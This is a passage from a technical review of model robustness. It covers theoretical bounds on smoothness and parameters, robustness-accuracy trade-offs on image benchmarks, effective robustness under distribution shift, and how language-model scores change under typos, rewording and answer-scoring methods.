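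Bubeck and Sellke show that $nd$ parameters are necessary and nearly sufficient. In the distributions they consider, any two training points are almost certainly at least 1 apart. We can therefore build a function that is zero almost everywhere, with a gentle bump around each training point as high as that point's label. This function fits every label, has a small Lipschitz constant and needs about $n(d+1)$ parameters. But a new input would almost certainly be too far from every bump, so the function would return zero. The law concerns only smoothness and fit to the training data, so a model can do well on both and still be useless on new inputs.

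### Other assumptions, classifiers and new data

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption and proved a weaker bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for any distribution in a bounded space. This leaves open whether about one parameter per example is enough. They point out that models with about a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. A requirement of $nd$ parameters would mean 150 million if $d$ were the number of pixel values.

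Wu and colleagues also proved that no model, however large, can fit noisy labels this closely with a Lipschitz constant much below $n^{1/d}$, because the examples crowd together as their number grows. For 60,000 examples, $n^{1/d}$ is about 3 in ten dimensions but only 1.01 in 784. Crowding therefore matters only if the data have few effective dimensions or the examples are extremely numerous.

A classifier needs a different measure of smoothness because its output jumps from one class to another. The Lipschitz constant of its underlying score doesn't help either, since doubling every score doubles the constant without changing any answer. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the answer changes. It proves that if a classifier fits noisy training labels better than any classifier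 in the same family could predict new ones, its class stability is at most of the order of $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, provided $p$ is at least $n$ and $d$ is large. High stability again requires about $nd$ parameters. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, wider networks were more stable. Because class stability is an average, a classifier with high class stability can still have some inputs very close to a boundary.

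*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the law with performance on new data, which Bubeck and Sellke had left as an open problem. If a model's Lipschitz constant is $L$, a change of length $\rho$ can move its output by at most $L\rho$. Its robust risk on the training examples is therefore at most $(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\rho)^2$, where $\hat R$ is its mean squared error on them. On new data, its robust risk is at least the noise variance $\sigma^2$. For example, if $\sigma^2=0.25$, $\hat R=0.01$, $L=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, the robust risk is at most 0.04 on the training examples but at least 0.25 on new data.

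This gap lets More and colleagues derive lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. For all the functions in a class taken together, the bound is of order $n^{1/d}$, as in Wu and colleagues' result. For only the functions with a small error, the bound also depends on the size of the perturbation.

### What the theorems do not establish

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with earlier experiments on handwritten digits, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. If the digits really vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions, the law predicts that a robust model needs 1 million to 10 million parameters, which roughly matches the experiments. For ImageNet, they estimated 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had at most about 1 billion. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not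 exist yet because networks were too small, but called the comparison highly speculative.

The ImageNet estimate depends heavily on its inputs. It assumes an effective dimension of about 2,000, but Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40, which would reduce the requirement to roughly 600 million parameters. They also counted 14 million images, while the usual ImageNet benchmark has about 1.3 million training images. With both lower figures, the networks of 2021 would already have been large enough.

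Even with reliable figures, the law would only rule out smoothness in small models that fit their training data below the noise level. A large model may still not be smooth, because training may find a steep function even when a smooth one exists. The fifty copies of ResNet-50 all had the same number of parameters, yet some were much more accurate than others on pixelated images. The law also doesn't apply to a model whose training stops before it memorises noise. Because the Lipschitz constant is a maximum over all possible inputs, a steep region between two meaningless images would raise it without affecting any photograph.

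von Berg and colleagues suggest that their result may help to explain why large language models generalise. The condition about noise would have to hold there too, and it probably doesn't in pretraining, where a model usually sees most of its text only a few times and doesn't memorise all of it.

### Whether robust models must be less accurate

As an error rate, robust risk has two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)=R(f)+\Pr\big[f\text{ is right at }x\text{ but wrong somewhere in }S(x)\big].$$

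Suppose one model gets 4% of unmodified images wrong, and small changes can make it get another 30% wrong. A second model gets 6% wrong, and small changes can make it get another 20% wrong. The second model has a lower robust risk (26% against 34%) but a worse average score. Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is unavoidable on real data or whether some other model could do better on both measures.

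Tsipras and colleagues used an artificial task to prove that the conflict between robustness and accuracy can be unavoidable, but their proof doesn't establish that it is unavoidable for photographs. Measurements of existing models do show a loss of accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robustness to attack, with ordinary models. For 90 of them, he could find the accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same design.

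| Images and size of the attack | Models compared | Mean loss of accuracy on unmodified images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value changed by up to 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total straight-line change up to 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, each value changed by up to 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, each value changed by up to 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |

No robust model beat its matched baseline by more than 0.4 points. The baselines come from separate publications with different training recipes, so the comparison isn't exact, but the accuracy losses are too large and consistent to dismiss. These losses have shrunk over time. On ImageNet, the mean accuracy of robust models on unmodified images rose from 60% for those published in 2020 to 77% for those published in 2024, while the best ordinary accuracy rose by less than a point. Some of the earlier loss must have come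 from the methods and models rather than the data.

In 2020, Yang and colleagues argued that common image datasets don't force a trade-off, because images from different classes lie much further apart than the changes that attackers may make. The logic is simple for two classes. If every image in class A is at least $2r$ from every image in class B, define

$$f(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,B)-\mathrm{dist}(x,A)}{2r},$$

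where the distances are to the nearest image in each class. This function is at least 1 on class A and at most $-1$ on class B, and its Lipschitz constant is at most $1/r$. Its sign therefore gives the right answer for every image in the dataset, even after any change shorter than $r$.

The argument shows that an accurate and robust function exists for those images, but not that a network can learn one that also works on new images. Defining this function requires knowing the class of every image in advance, and classifying new photographs by their nearest labelled neighbour usually works badly.

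*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes another explanation, Nakkiran's proposal that robustness conflicts with simplicity, so accuracy falls because the available models are not complex enough to be both robust and accurate. The law of robustness is consistent with this view but doesn't prove it. Training against attacks can even improve ordinary accuracy on easy data. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a larger network this way to recognize handwritten digits, the error rate on unmodified images fell from 1.14% to 0.78%.

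A shortage of data is another possible cause. Wu and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues about two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with different centres. Learning to classify them robustly can take about $\sqrt d$ times as many examples as learning to classify them accurately, where $d$ is the number of values in each input. The reason is again that small effects add up. A learner with few examples estimates every weight slightly wrongly. These errors mostly cancel on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make them all add up, so robust classification needs more precise weights. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, the factor would be about 55, but this gives only a sense of scale because photographs do not follow two normal distributions.

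### The CIFAR-10 record and its apparent ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested how much robustness improves with more data and larger models. There were only 50,000 real training images, so they used generative models to produce more. Their best network trained on 500 million samples and classified 93.68% of unmodified test images correctly. Its accuracy was 73.71%, compared with a previous record of about 71%, under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, which could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

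The record has moved little since. According to Bunzel, the top RobustBench entry in July 2026 had an accuracy of 75.28%, and the newest entry of any kind dated from 2024. That entry is Bartoldson and colleagues' network, modified with a method from *MeanSparse* (2024) that suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals after training. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the unmodified network first, probably because it used an older copy of the leaderboard. Higher results may exist that nobody has submitted.

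To predict the effect of further scaling, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They fitted the loss with a formula that, for training images of perfect quality, becomes

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that would remain however large both became. The fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off at about 90%. Even getting close to that would take around $10^{30}$ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The estimate extends far beyond the experiments and applies to one family of networks and one way of training them, so a better method could have a different ceiling.

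Bartoldson and colleagues then had three team members and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 altered images that their best network got wrong. The three people classified about 64% correctly on average, and each did much worse than on the unaltered versions. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice, because the image now seemed to show a different object. The other invalid images showed nothing clear.

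If people classified all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The match is suggestive, but it rests on three people who all worked on the study. The human figure also doesn't measure how well people resist attack, because the attacks targeted the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the human average to 96.5%, so most of the gap remains.

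The invalid images also weaken the argument from separation. Even when two photographs in a dataset are far apart, a small change to one can produce a picture that people would label differently, because the altered picture doesn't have to resemble any other photograph in the dataset. At 8/255, the usual robust risk therefore penalises some answers that people would accept, and part of the apparent conflict with accuracy may come from the choice of perturbation set.

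## Whether better average accuracy brings robustness in image models

Image models that score higher on ordinary photographs usually score higher on unfamiliar or altered ones too. If that held everywhere, choosing models by average performance would also make them more robust, and the argument that it produces fragile models would matter little in practice. This evidence is a serious objection to that argument because it comes from measurements of hundreds of real models, while parts of the argument rely on constructed tasks.

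### A second ImageNet test set

By 2019, researchers had compared models on the same ImageNet photographs for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues suspected that repeatedly selecting models this way might have produced ones suited to those particular photographs. To find out, they collected 10,000 new photographs in the same thousand categories, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took candidate pictures from Flickr and paid annotators to confirm the labels. They called the new test set ImageNetV2 and built a similar one for CIFAR-10.

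Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2 and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test to about 1.7. Later models gained more on the new photographs than on the old ones, when they should have gained less if selection had favoured models that exploited quirks of the old photographs.

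The size of the drop in accuracy is less certain than the ranking of the models. Models scored slightly higher than on the original test when ImageNetV2 included only the pictures whose labels annotators confirmed most consistently. In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the new set was matched to the old one for difficulty. Correcting for this bias left about 3.6 of the 11.7 percentage points unexplained.

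### Effective robustness

A model with high accuracy on new photographs may simply be a better classifier, with no special resistance to change. In 2020, Taori and colleagues separated these two things in a study of 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts a standard model's accuracy on changed data from its accuracy on ordinary data. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy beyond that prediction:

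$$E(f)=A_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(A_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose standard models with 76% accuracy on ImageNet typically score 64% on ImageNetV2. A model that scores 76% on ImageNet and 70% on ImageNetV2 then has an effective robustness of 6 points. A model that scores 85% and 75% makes fewer mistakes on both tests, but it has no effective robustness if 75% is typical of standard models with 85% accuracy on ImageNet.

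Most models that researchers had designed or trained to be robust showed no effective robustness to natural changes, such as photographs from a new source. Robustness to synthetic changes, such as added noise, often did not carry over to natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but left most of the accuracy gap.

Miller and colleagues found in 2021 that the relation also holds for satellite images, wildlife photographs and estimates of an object's position. After they rescaled the accuracies, the models fell close to a straight line, regardless of their design, size or length of training. On one variant of CIFAR-10, simple methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers fell on the same line as neural networks. The relation was weaker for some synthetic corruptions and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the test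 images come from a different hospital than the training images.

These results support only part of the objection. Models higher on the line make fewer errors on changed data, but they are only as robust as their accuracy predicts.

### Why the line can slope either way

Miller and colleagues offered a simple model of why the line appears. Suppose there are two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and each input is $y\mu$ plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with a weight vector $w$ of length 1 is right with probability $\Phi(w\cdot\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a change multiplies the class centres by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, the accuracy becomes $\Phi\big(\tfrac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,w\cdot\mu/\sigma\big)$. Therefore

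$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shifted}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{clean}}).$$

The result no longer depends on the weights, so every classifier falls on the same line. Moving the centres a moderate distance in a random direction also has little effect, because in high dimensions that direction is almost at right angles to any particular $w$.

But a change that acts on particular features can reverse this relationship, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse after the change. For example, in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, each weak feature has a mean of $0.1y$ and noise with a standard deviation of 1, so a classifier that averages $k$ of them has an accuracy of $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{k})$. The table compares a change that weakens every weak feature by a fifth with one that reverses them.

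| Features averaged | Ordinary inputs | Every feature a fifth weaker | Every feature reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84.1% | 78.8% | 15.9% |
| 400 | 97.7% | 94.5% | 2.3% |
| 900 | 99.87% | 99.2% | 0.13% |

After the even weakening, the best classifier is still the best, and going from 100 features to 400 raises accuracy more on changed inputs than on ordinary ones, but after the reversal the classifiers rank in the opposite order. The effect of better average accuracy on robustness therefore depends on whether a real change weakens most useful features together or reverses the ones that high-scoring models use most.

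Misleading correlations are the most obvious reason that better average accuracy might come with less robustness. In pneumonia experiments by Zech and colleagues, a stronger link between hospital and disease raised the score at familiar hospitals without a matching gain at a new one. In 2022, Teney and colleagues reported real datasets on which models with higher accuracy under ordinary conditions tended to have lower accuracy under changed conditions. They argued that earlier surveys had missed such cases partly because of which models they included. A survey limited to models with high ordinary accuracy will contain few that are more stable but less accurate.

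Yu and colleagues' tests of methods that predict accuracy without labels provide further, indirect evidence. The method that uses agreement between models is based on the line, and its scores ranked models almost perfectly on ImageNetV2 (a rank correlation of 0.996) but tended to rank them backwards on Camelyon17 (−0.64) and CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays (−0.53). The ten methods as a group also did badly on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird, and CelebA, where most blond people in the training photographs are women. Models trained on CelebA tend to confidently label blond men as not blond. The failures disappeared when the researchers split a different dataset by category, which created subgroups without a strong misleading correlation.

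Correcting for misleading correlations can lower accuracy on other examples. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes two models that answer questions about pictures. As they were fine-tuned on more examples with misleading correlations, their accuracy rose on new examples of that kind and fell on examples without them. A test made up mainly of ordinary examples could therefore rank a corrected model below the original.

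### Size and variety of the training data

CLIP departed furthest from the line. OpenAI trained this model on 400 million picture-caption pairs to match pictures with their captions. It can classify an image by choosing the category name that fits best, with no training on ImageNet's labels. In 2021, Radford and colleagues compared it with ResNet-101, an ordinary network with the same ImageNet accuracy.

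| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |

Because the two models tie on ImageNet, the differences in the other rows are roughly CLIP's effective robustness. A developer who looked only at ImageNet accuracy would have had no reason to prefer CLIP.

CLIP differed from ordinary networks in several ways, including its use of captions, its loss and the amount of training data. In 2022, Fang and colleagues tested separately whether these differences explained its robustness. CLIP-style models trained on part of ImageNet, paired with the images' original Flickr text, showed little or no effective robustness. Networks trained without captions on more varied images did show it. The researchers concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause and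 that the other factors contributed little.

However, effective robustness depends on the reference test. ImageNet test images are closer to the training data of a network trained on ImageNet than to CLIP's training data, so comparing the two at equal ImageNet accuracy may understate how good CLIP is on web images in general. When Shi and colleagues used more than one reference test in 2023, the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models shrank. These models may seem more robust partly because their training data included drawings and odd viewpoints.

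Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They tested the models with fixed or random alterations: colour changes, geometric masks, replaced backgrounds, corruptions and artistic versions of the same categories. Despite the word "adversarial" in the title, they did not search for the worst change to each image. They measured the share of correctly classified images that a model got wrong after the alteration.

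This failure rate was 3.2 points lower on average with ten times as much data. But larger datasets usually went with larger models. When the researchers fitted both together, ten times as much data accounted for only 0.46 points and a model ten times larger for 12.5. A regression on 36 public models can't separate the two effects cleanly, because the models also differ in design and training. Still, it gives little support to the idea that more data alone is enough.

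The source of the data seemed to matter more. At the same dataset size, models trained on web-crawled images had failure rates about 7 percentage points higher. The most robust model was the largest version of DINOv2, which Meta trained without labels on 142 million selected images. Its failure rate was 10.3%, and the best models trained on 155 times as many images had slightly higher rates. Meta selected many of DINOv2's training images because they resembled existing collections, including ImageNet, so part of its advantage on altered ImageNet photographs may come from training on similar images.

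Filtering training data can also leave a model vulnerable to particular changes. Zimmerli and colleagues compared four CLIP models of similar size, one of which was trained on data filtered for quality. That model was among the best under changes of colour and saturation, but when the researchers overlaid images with circles of about 55% opacity, it failed on 87.7% of the images it had previously got right, more than any of the others. They suggest that the filter had removed pictures of partly hidden objects. Larger training sets also helped much more with artistic versions of images than with noisy or blurred ones, probably because the web has many drawings and paintings but relatively few badly corrupted photographs.

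### Foundation models under compression, blur and changes of light

A vision foundation model converts an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use for many tasks. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured how far embeddings move under nine ordinary kinds of image change. They made several versions of each image and calculated the radius of the smallest ball containing all their embeddings. None of the four CLIP models and two DINOv2 models they tested was generally stable.

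They also measured how much accuracy the best classifier from each family lost. The DINOv2 classifier, unlike the CLIP classifier, had an extra layer trained on labelled images. Losses in the table are in percentage points, averaged over several strengths of each change. Food101 is a set of photographs of dishes.

| | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
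| Accuracy without changes | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| JPEG compression | −3.3 | −2.0 | −4.6 | −2.9 |
| Brightness | −2.1 | −0.9 | −3.6 | −3.3 |
| Contrast | −1.1 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −2.3 |
| Gaussian noise | −2.4 | −0.9 | −5.4 | −4.4 |
| Fog | −2.4 | −0.5 | −3.7 | −3.2 |
| Elastic distortion | −4.9 | −1.6 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| Frost | −7.0 | −3.0 | −12.7 | −9.1 |
| Defocus blur | −8.3 | −4.4 | −10.3 | −7.1 |
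| Glass blur | −9.4 | −3.7 | −9.1 | −6.8 |

The more accurate classifier lost less accuracy in every row except contrast on Food101, which supports the objection. Compression, brightness and contrast lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points, which is small compared with the collapse of the older ResNet-50 on heavily altered images. But these losses are averages, which can hide photographs that a model misclassifies at one setting and classifies correctly at the next.

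Model size had no consistent effect on the stability of the embeddings. Larger CLIP models were generally less stable than smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 model was more stable than the smaller one. This doesn't contradict Zimmerli and colleagues' finding that larger models usually made fewer new mistakes, because an embedding can shift a lot without changing the model's answer.

Strong changes to an image can still lower a model's score sharply. *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2026) tests a system that labels each region of a picture. The system scored 84.5 on clean images and 82.0 under the strongest contrast change, but only 47.5 under the strongest noise.

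### Average losses and worst losses

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested open models that answer questions about pictures, altering the pictures with 133 settings of noise, blur, weather effects, and changes to colour and geometry. On MMBench, where most answers depend on seeing the picture, the nine models they compared directly scored between 85.3% and 90.7% on unaltered pictures.

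In the reported figures, models with higher clean accuracy also had lower average error across the alterations, with a rank correlation of about −0.85. Much of this correlation is automatic, because most of the mild alterations lower accuracy by a percentage point or less, so the average error on altered pictures consists largely of mistakes the model already makes on clean ones.

The models' largest losses in any one setting, however, ranged from 26 to 34 points, and their rank correlation with clean accuracy was about −0.2, which with nine models is indistinguishable from zero. A model with 4 billion parameters had the smallest of these losses, and a version with 30 billion lost three points more. How bad an alteration looked to people also poorly predicted how much accuracy the models lost. Strong darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while a faint glass blur lowered it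 by 8.1.

On MMMU-Pro, a harder test of specialist knowledge, the better models tended to have larger worst losses (a correlation of about 0.75). Some weaker models hardly used the pictures. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 31.5% of the questions correctly with them and 24.4% without, so damaging a picture could not lower its score much.

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, reports that another benchmark, MMRobust-Bench, found only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness in these models. The difference from the older ImageNet studies may come mostly from how robustness is measured. Accuracy on altered data often closely follows accuracy on clean data, but the drop in accuracy caused by the alteration doesn't have to follow it.

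### How far an average score can guide a choice

The objection that better average accuracy brings robustness holds only when the difference in accuracy is large and the change weakens most features alike. If one model is ten points better than another on varied photographs, it will probably also be better on a new collection of similar photographs or under mild blur. Rejecting the more accurate model because high scores favour fragile features would usually lead to more errors.

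The link between average accuracy and robustness does not extend to deliberate attacks, because the networks that resist them best usually have lower accuracy on unaltered images. It also does not help in choosing between models with nearly equal accuracy, such as the fifty copies of ResNet-50.

Models often score almost the same on easy tests. Zimmerli and colleagues tested models on ten easily distinguished ImageNet categories, where ResNet-50 scored 99.9% and a CLIP model 99.3%. Under a heavy geometric mask, ResNet-50 fell to 26% and the CLIP model to 69%, while six people averaged over 93%. The easy test therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order for robustness to the mask, though a harder test on unmasked images might have separated them better.

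*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly how well accuracy on clean images carries over to altered ones. The study tested 44 classifiers, from AlexNet to recent foundation models, on a thousand ImageNet pictures that other researchers had displayed on a screen or printed, then photographed under many camera and lighting settings. On a subset of these pictures, average accuracy fell from about 90% to 67% for the screen photographs and 26% for the prints, some of which were extremely degraded.

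A relation fitted on other groups of models predicted each model's accuracy under the milder conditions from its clean accuracy. The average error was 4.9 points for screens and 6.6 for prints. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a model predicted to be 5 points more accurate than another on the screen photographs would actually be more accurate about 72% of the time. Adding the models' accuracy and confidence on synthetic corruptions to the prediction cut the average errors to 2.7 and 3.0 points, which would raise the 72% to about 85%.

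## How language models respond to typos, rewording and reformatting

Researchers test how stable language models are by altering a benchmark's questions in ways that leave the correct answers the same, then comparing the scores. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues reported that changing only the format, such as the separators or capital letters, could move a model's accuracy on a single task by up to 76 points. Mizrahi and colleagues found in the same year that rewording a task's instructions could change how models ranked against one another. Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic, also in 2024, by turning 100 grade-school arithmetic problems into templates and generating new versions from them. Adding one clause that only seemed relevant cut accuracy by up to 65%.

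Those studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models are mostly more stable, but researchers disagree about by how much, partly because the way researchers score answers can make a model look less stable than it is.

### Fifteen changes to the same questions

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made fifteen types of change to the questions in six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Six types damaged the words or spacing. Three padded the prompt at both ends with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks. Three added material, such as a persona for the model to adopt or an emotional appeal. For the last three, GPT-4o reworded the question by replacing words, changing the sentence structure, or paraphrasing freely.

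To check that the questions still had the same answers, the researchers had GPT-5 judge 2,400 questions altered in the four ways most likely to do harm. It found only five that had lost something essential, for example because a split in "greater than" had spoiled a comparison. Three human experts agreed with GPT-5 on 94% of a smaller sample.

The table gives the change in accuracy for the two commercial models, in percentage points, averaged over the six tests.

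| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy on unaltered questions* | *78.6%* | *74.0%* |
| Typos | −4.3 | −9.3 |
| Common short words removed | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Runs of extra spaces | −6.5 | −4.5 |
| Words merged | −1.9 | −3.8 |
| Words split | −1.9 | −3.6 |
| Spaces around punctuation | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Padding with quotation marks | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Padding with spaces | +1.5 | +0.8 |
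| Padding with line breaks | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Persona added | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| Emotional appeal added | −0.6 | −4.1 |
| Explanatory paraphrase added | −1.6 | −4.8 |
| Words replaced | −0.1 | −4.8 |
| Sentence structure changed | −0.4 | −5.7 |
| Free rewording | +0.1 | −4.6 |

Averaged over all fifteen changes, Claude lost 1.5 points and GPT-5 lost 4.1. The largest losses came from changes that damaged the words or spacing, sometimes severely. The typo test gave every word a 50% chance of being selected for misspelling, so the first row shows the effect of badly garbling a question rather than adding a single typo.

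Every change except typos, missing words and padding lowered GPT-5's score by 3.5 to 5.7 points, whether it added a persona before a clear question or ran words together. This is odd because, if the model were struggling to understand damaged text, the persona should have lowered its score less. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, as many evaluators do to save money, and they regard its scores as a lower bound on what it can do. The averages are also rough because they come from only six tests, and the 95% interval for GPT-5's largest loss from rewording runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

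The study also covered six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Llama and Qwen families. Padding the prompt lowered these models' scores the most. Adding five quotation marks at each end lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points and Qwen3-8B's by 16.5. Rewording lowered the three Qwen models' scores by about a point at most and slightly raised the scores of two of the Llama models. The pattern fits the earlier measurements of hidden states, in which typos changed a model's internal numbers more than paraphrases did.

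A higher average score gave little protection against damaged words. Accuracy on unaltered questions ranged from 43% to 82% across the eight models, but the most harmful change of this kind lowered accuracy by between 6.5 and 9.4 points in all of them. The weakest model had the largest proportional loss, at more than a fifth of its correct answers, compared with about a twelfth for Claude.

Losses can be much larger when changes combine or when the model has to write more than the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU by about 45 points. On HumanEval, a programming test, damaged words in the prompt cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The model's approach was often right, but it copied the damage into its code, writing "numbe r" instead of "number", which kept the program from running.

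### Difficult questions and unstable ones

A model can score 85% because it always fails the same questions, or because it fails different ones depending on the wording. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by splitting the variance of the results. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question, and $P$ the version of it. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)}_{\text{difficulty of the question}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]}_{\text{effect of the version}}.$$

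The first term is large if some questions are consistently easier for the model than others, and the second is large if the model gets some versions of a question right and others wrong. The brittleness score is the second term's share of the total.

By this measure, the version of the question accounts for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The share can be high even if wording doesn't matter as much as knowledge. Two imaginary models that each answer several versions of 100 questions illustrate this.

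| | Right on every version | Right on half the versions | Wrong on every version | Total variance | Brittleness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0.128 | 20% |
| Model B | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.048 | 53% |

Both models are unstable on ten questions. Model B has the higher brittleness score only because there are no questions it always gets wrong, which makes its total variance smaller. The same effect may explain why the version of the question accounts for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now have most of the knowledge these tests require, so the remaining differences between them come from wording.

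The score also depends on the choice of changes, since harsher ones would raise it. The researchers ran each version only once, so any answer that would have changed on a second run of the same prompt counts as an effect of the wording. The second term is therefore an upper bound.

A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though many of these alterations were probably minor. Swapping two neighbouring models in a ranking of six gives a rank correlation of 0.94 between the old and new orders. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation was 0.91 after adding spaces around punctuation, which amounts to one or two such swaps, but only 0.63 after padding with line breaks, which is a much larger reordering. The 63% figure excludes the commercial models. Averaged over the six tests, Claude stayed ahead of GPT-5 under all fifteen changes.

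### Correct answers marked wrong

A year earlier, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) had argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. In many multiple-choice evaluations, the evaluator doesn't read the model's reply, but takes the option label with the highest next-token probability as its answer. If the wording of the prompt leads the model to start with "The correct answer is", those probabilities are a poor guide to the option it would then have named.

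Hua and colleagues gave seven models the questions from six tests in twelve templates, which differed in the wording of the instructions and in details such as whether the options had letters or numbers. They marked the replies in the usual mechanical way, then had another language model judge, given the question, whether each reply matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under mechanical marking, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the language model did the marking, the standard deviation was half a point. For the four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 under mechanical marking to 0.92 under the language model's marking.

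Mechanical marking can also produce stable rankings if it recognises equivalent expressions. When Hua and colleagues used software that does this on a set of competition mathematics problems, the rankings were just as stable as with a model as the judge. But better marking didn't remove all the instability. On GPQA, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

In the most informative part of the study, human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each test in all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either right in every template or wrong in every template. Hua and colleagues present this as evidence of stability, but the template changed whether the answer was right for more than a quarter of the questions, and for nearly half on GPQA. Gemma 2's average on ARC-Challenge barely moved, yet 7 of the 50 sampled questions changed between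 right and wrong at least once, with gains on some offsetting losses on others. Averaging over questions hides these changes, even when the answers are marked accurately.

The scoring method seems to have inflated the sensitivity measured in *Brittlebench* too. Romanou and colleagues let the models write freely but counted only an answer letter inside a particular tag. When the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, far below what guessing would give on questions that mostly have four options. The model probably often failed to put an answer in the tag.

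In a side experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, the researchers dropped every question for which they couldn't extract an answer, which allows a rough estimate of the effect of marking. Claude's accuracy on unaltered questions rose from 78.6% to 92.0%. Typos, missing words and extra spaces together lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points on average, compared with 5.1 points in the main results. The two analyses weight the questions differently, so marking may not explain the whole gap. When Claude reasoned step by step before answering, the loss was 2.4 points, a small improvement on 2.8.

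The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Hua and colleagues didn't test typos or damaged spacing, which still lower scores by two or three points even without the unreadable answers. Both studies found that plain rewording has little effect on the average score of most models, with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning as the main exception. A missing tag should count as an error if a program needs the tag to find the answer, but not if the reply is for a person, who will understand "It's B" without it.

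### Synonyms that change the question

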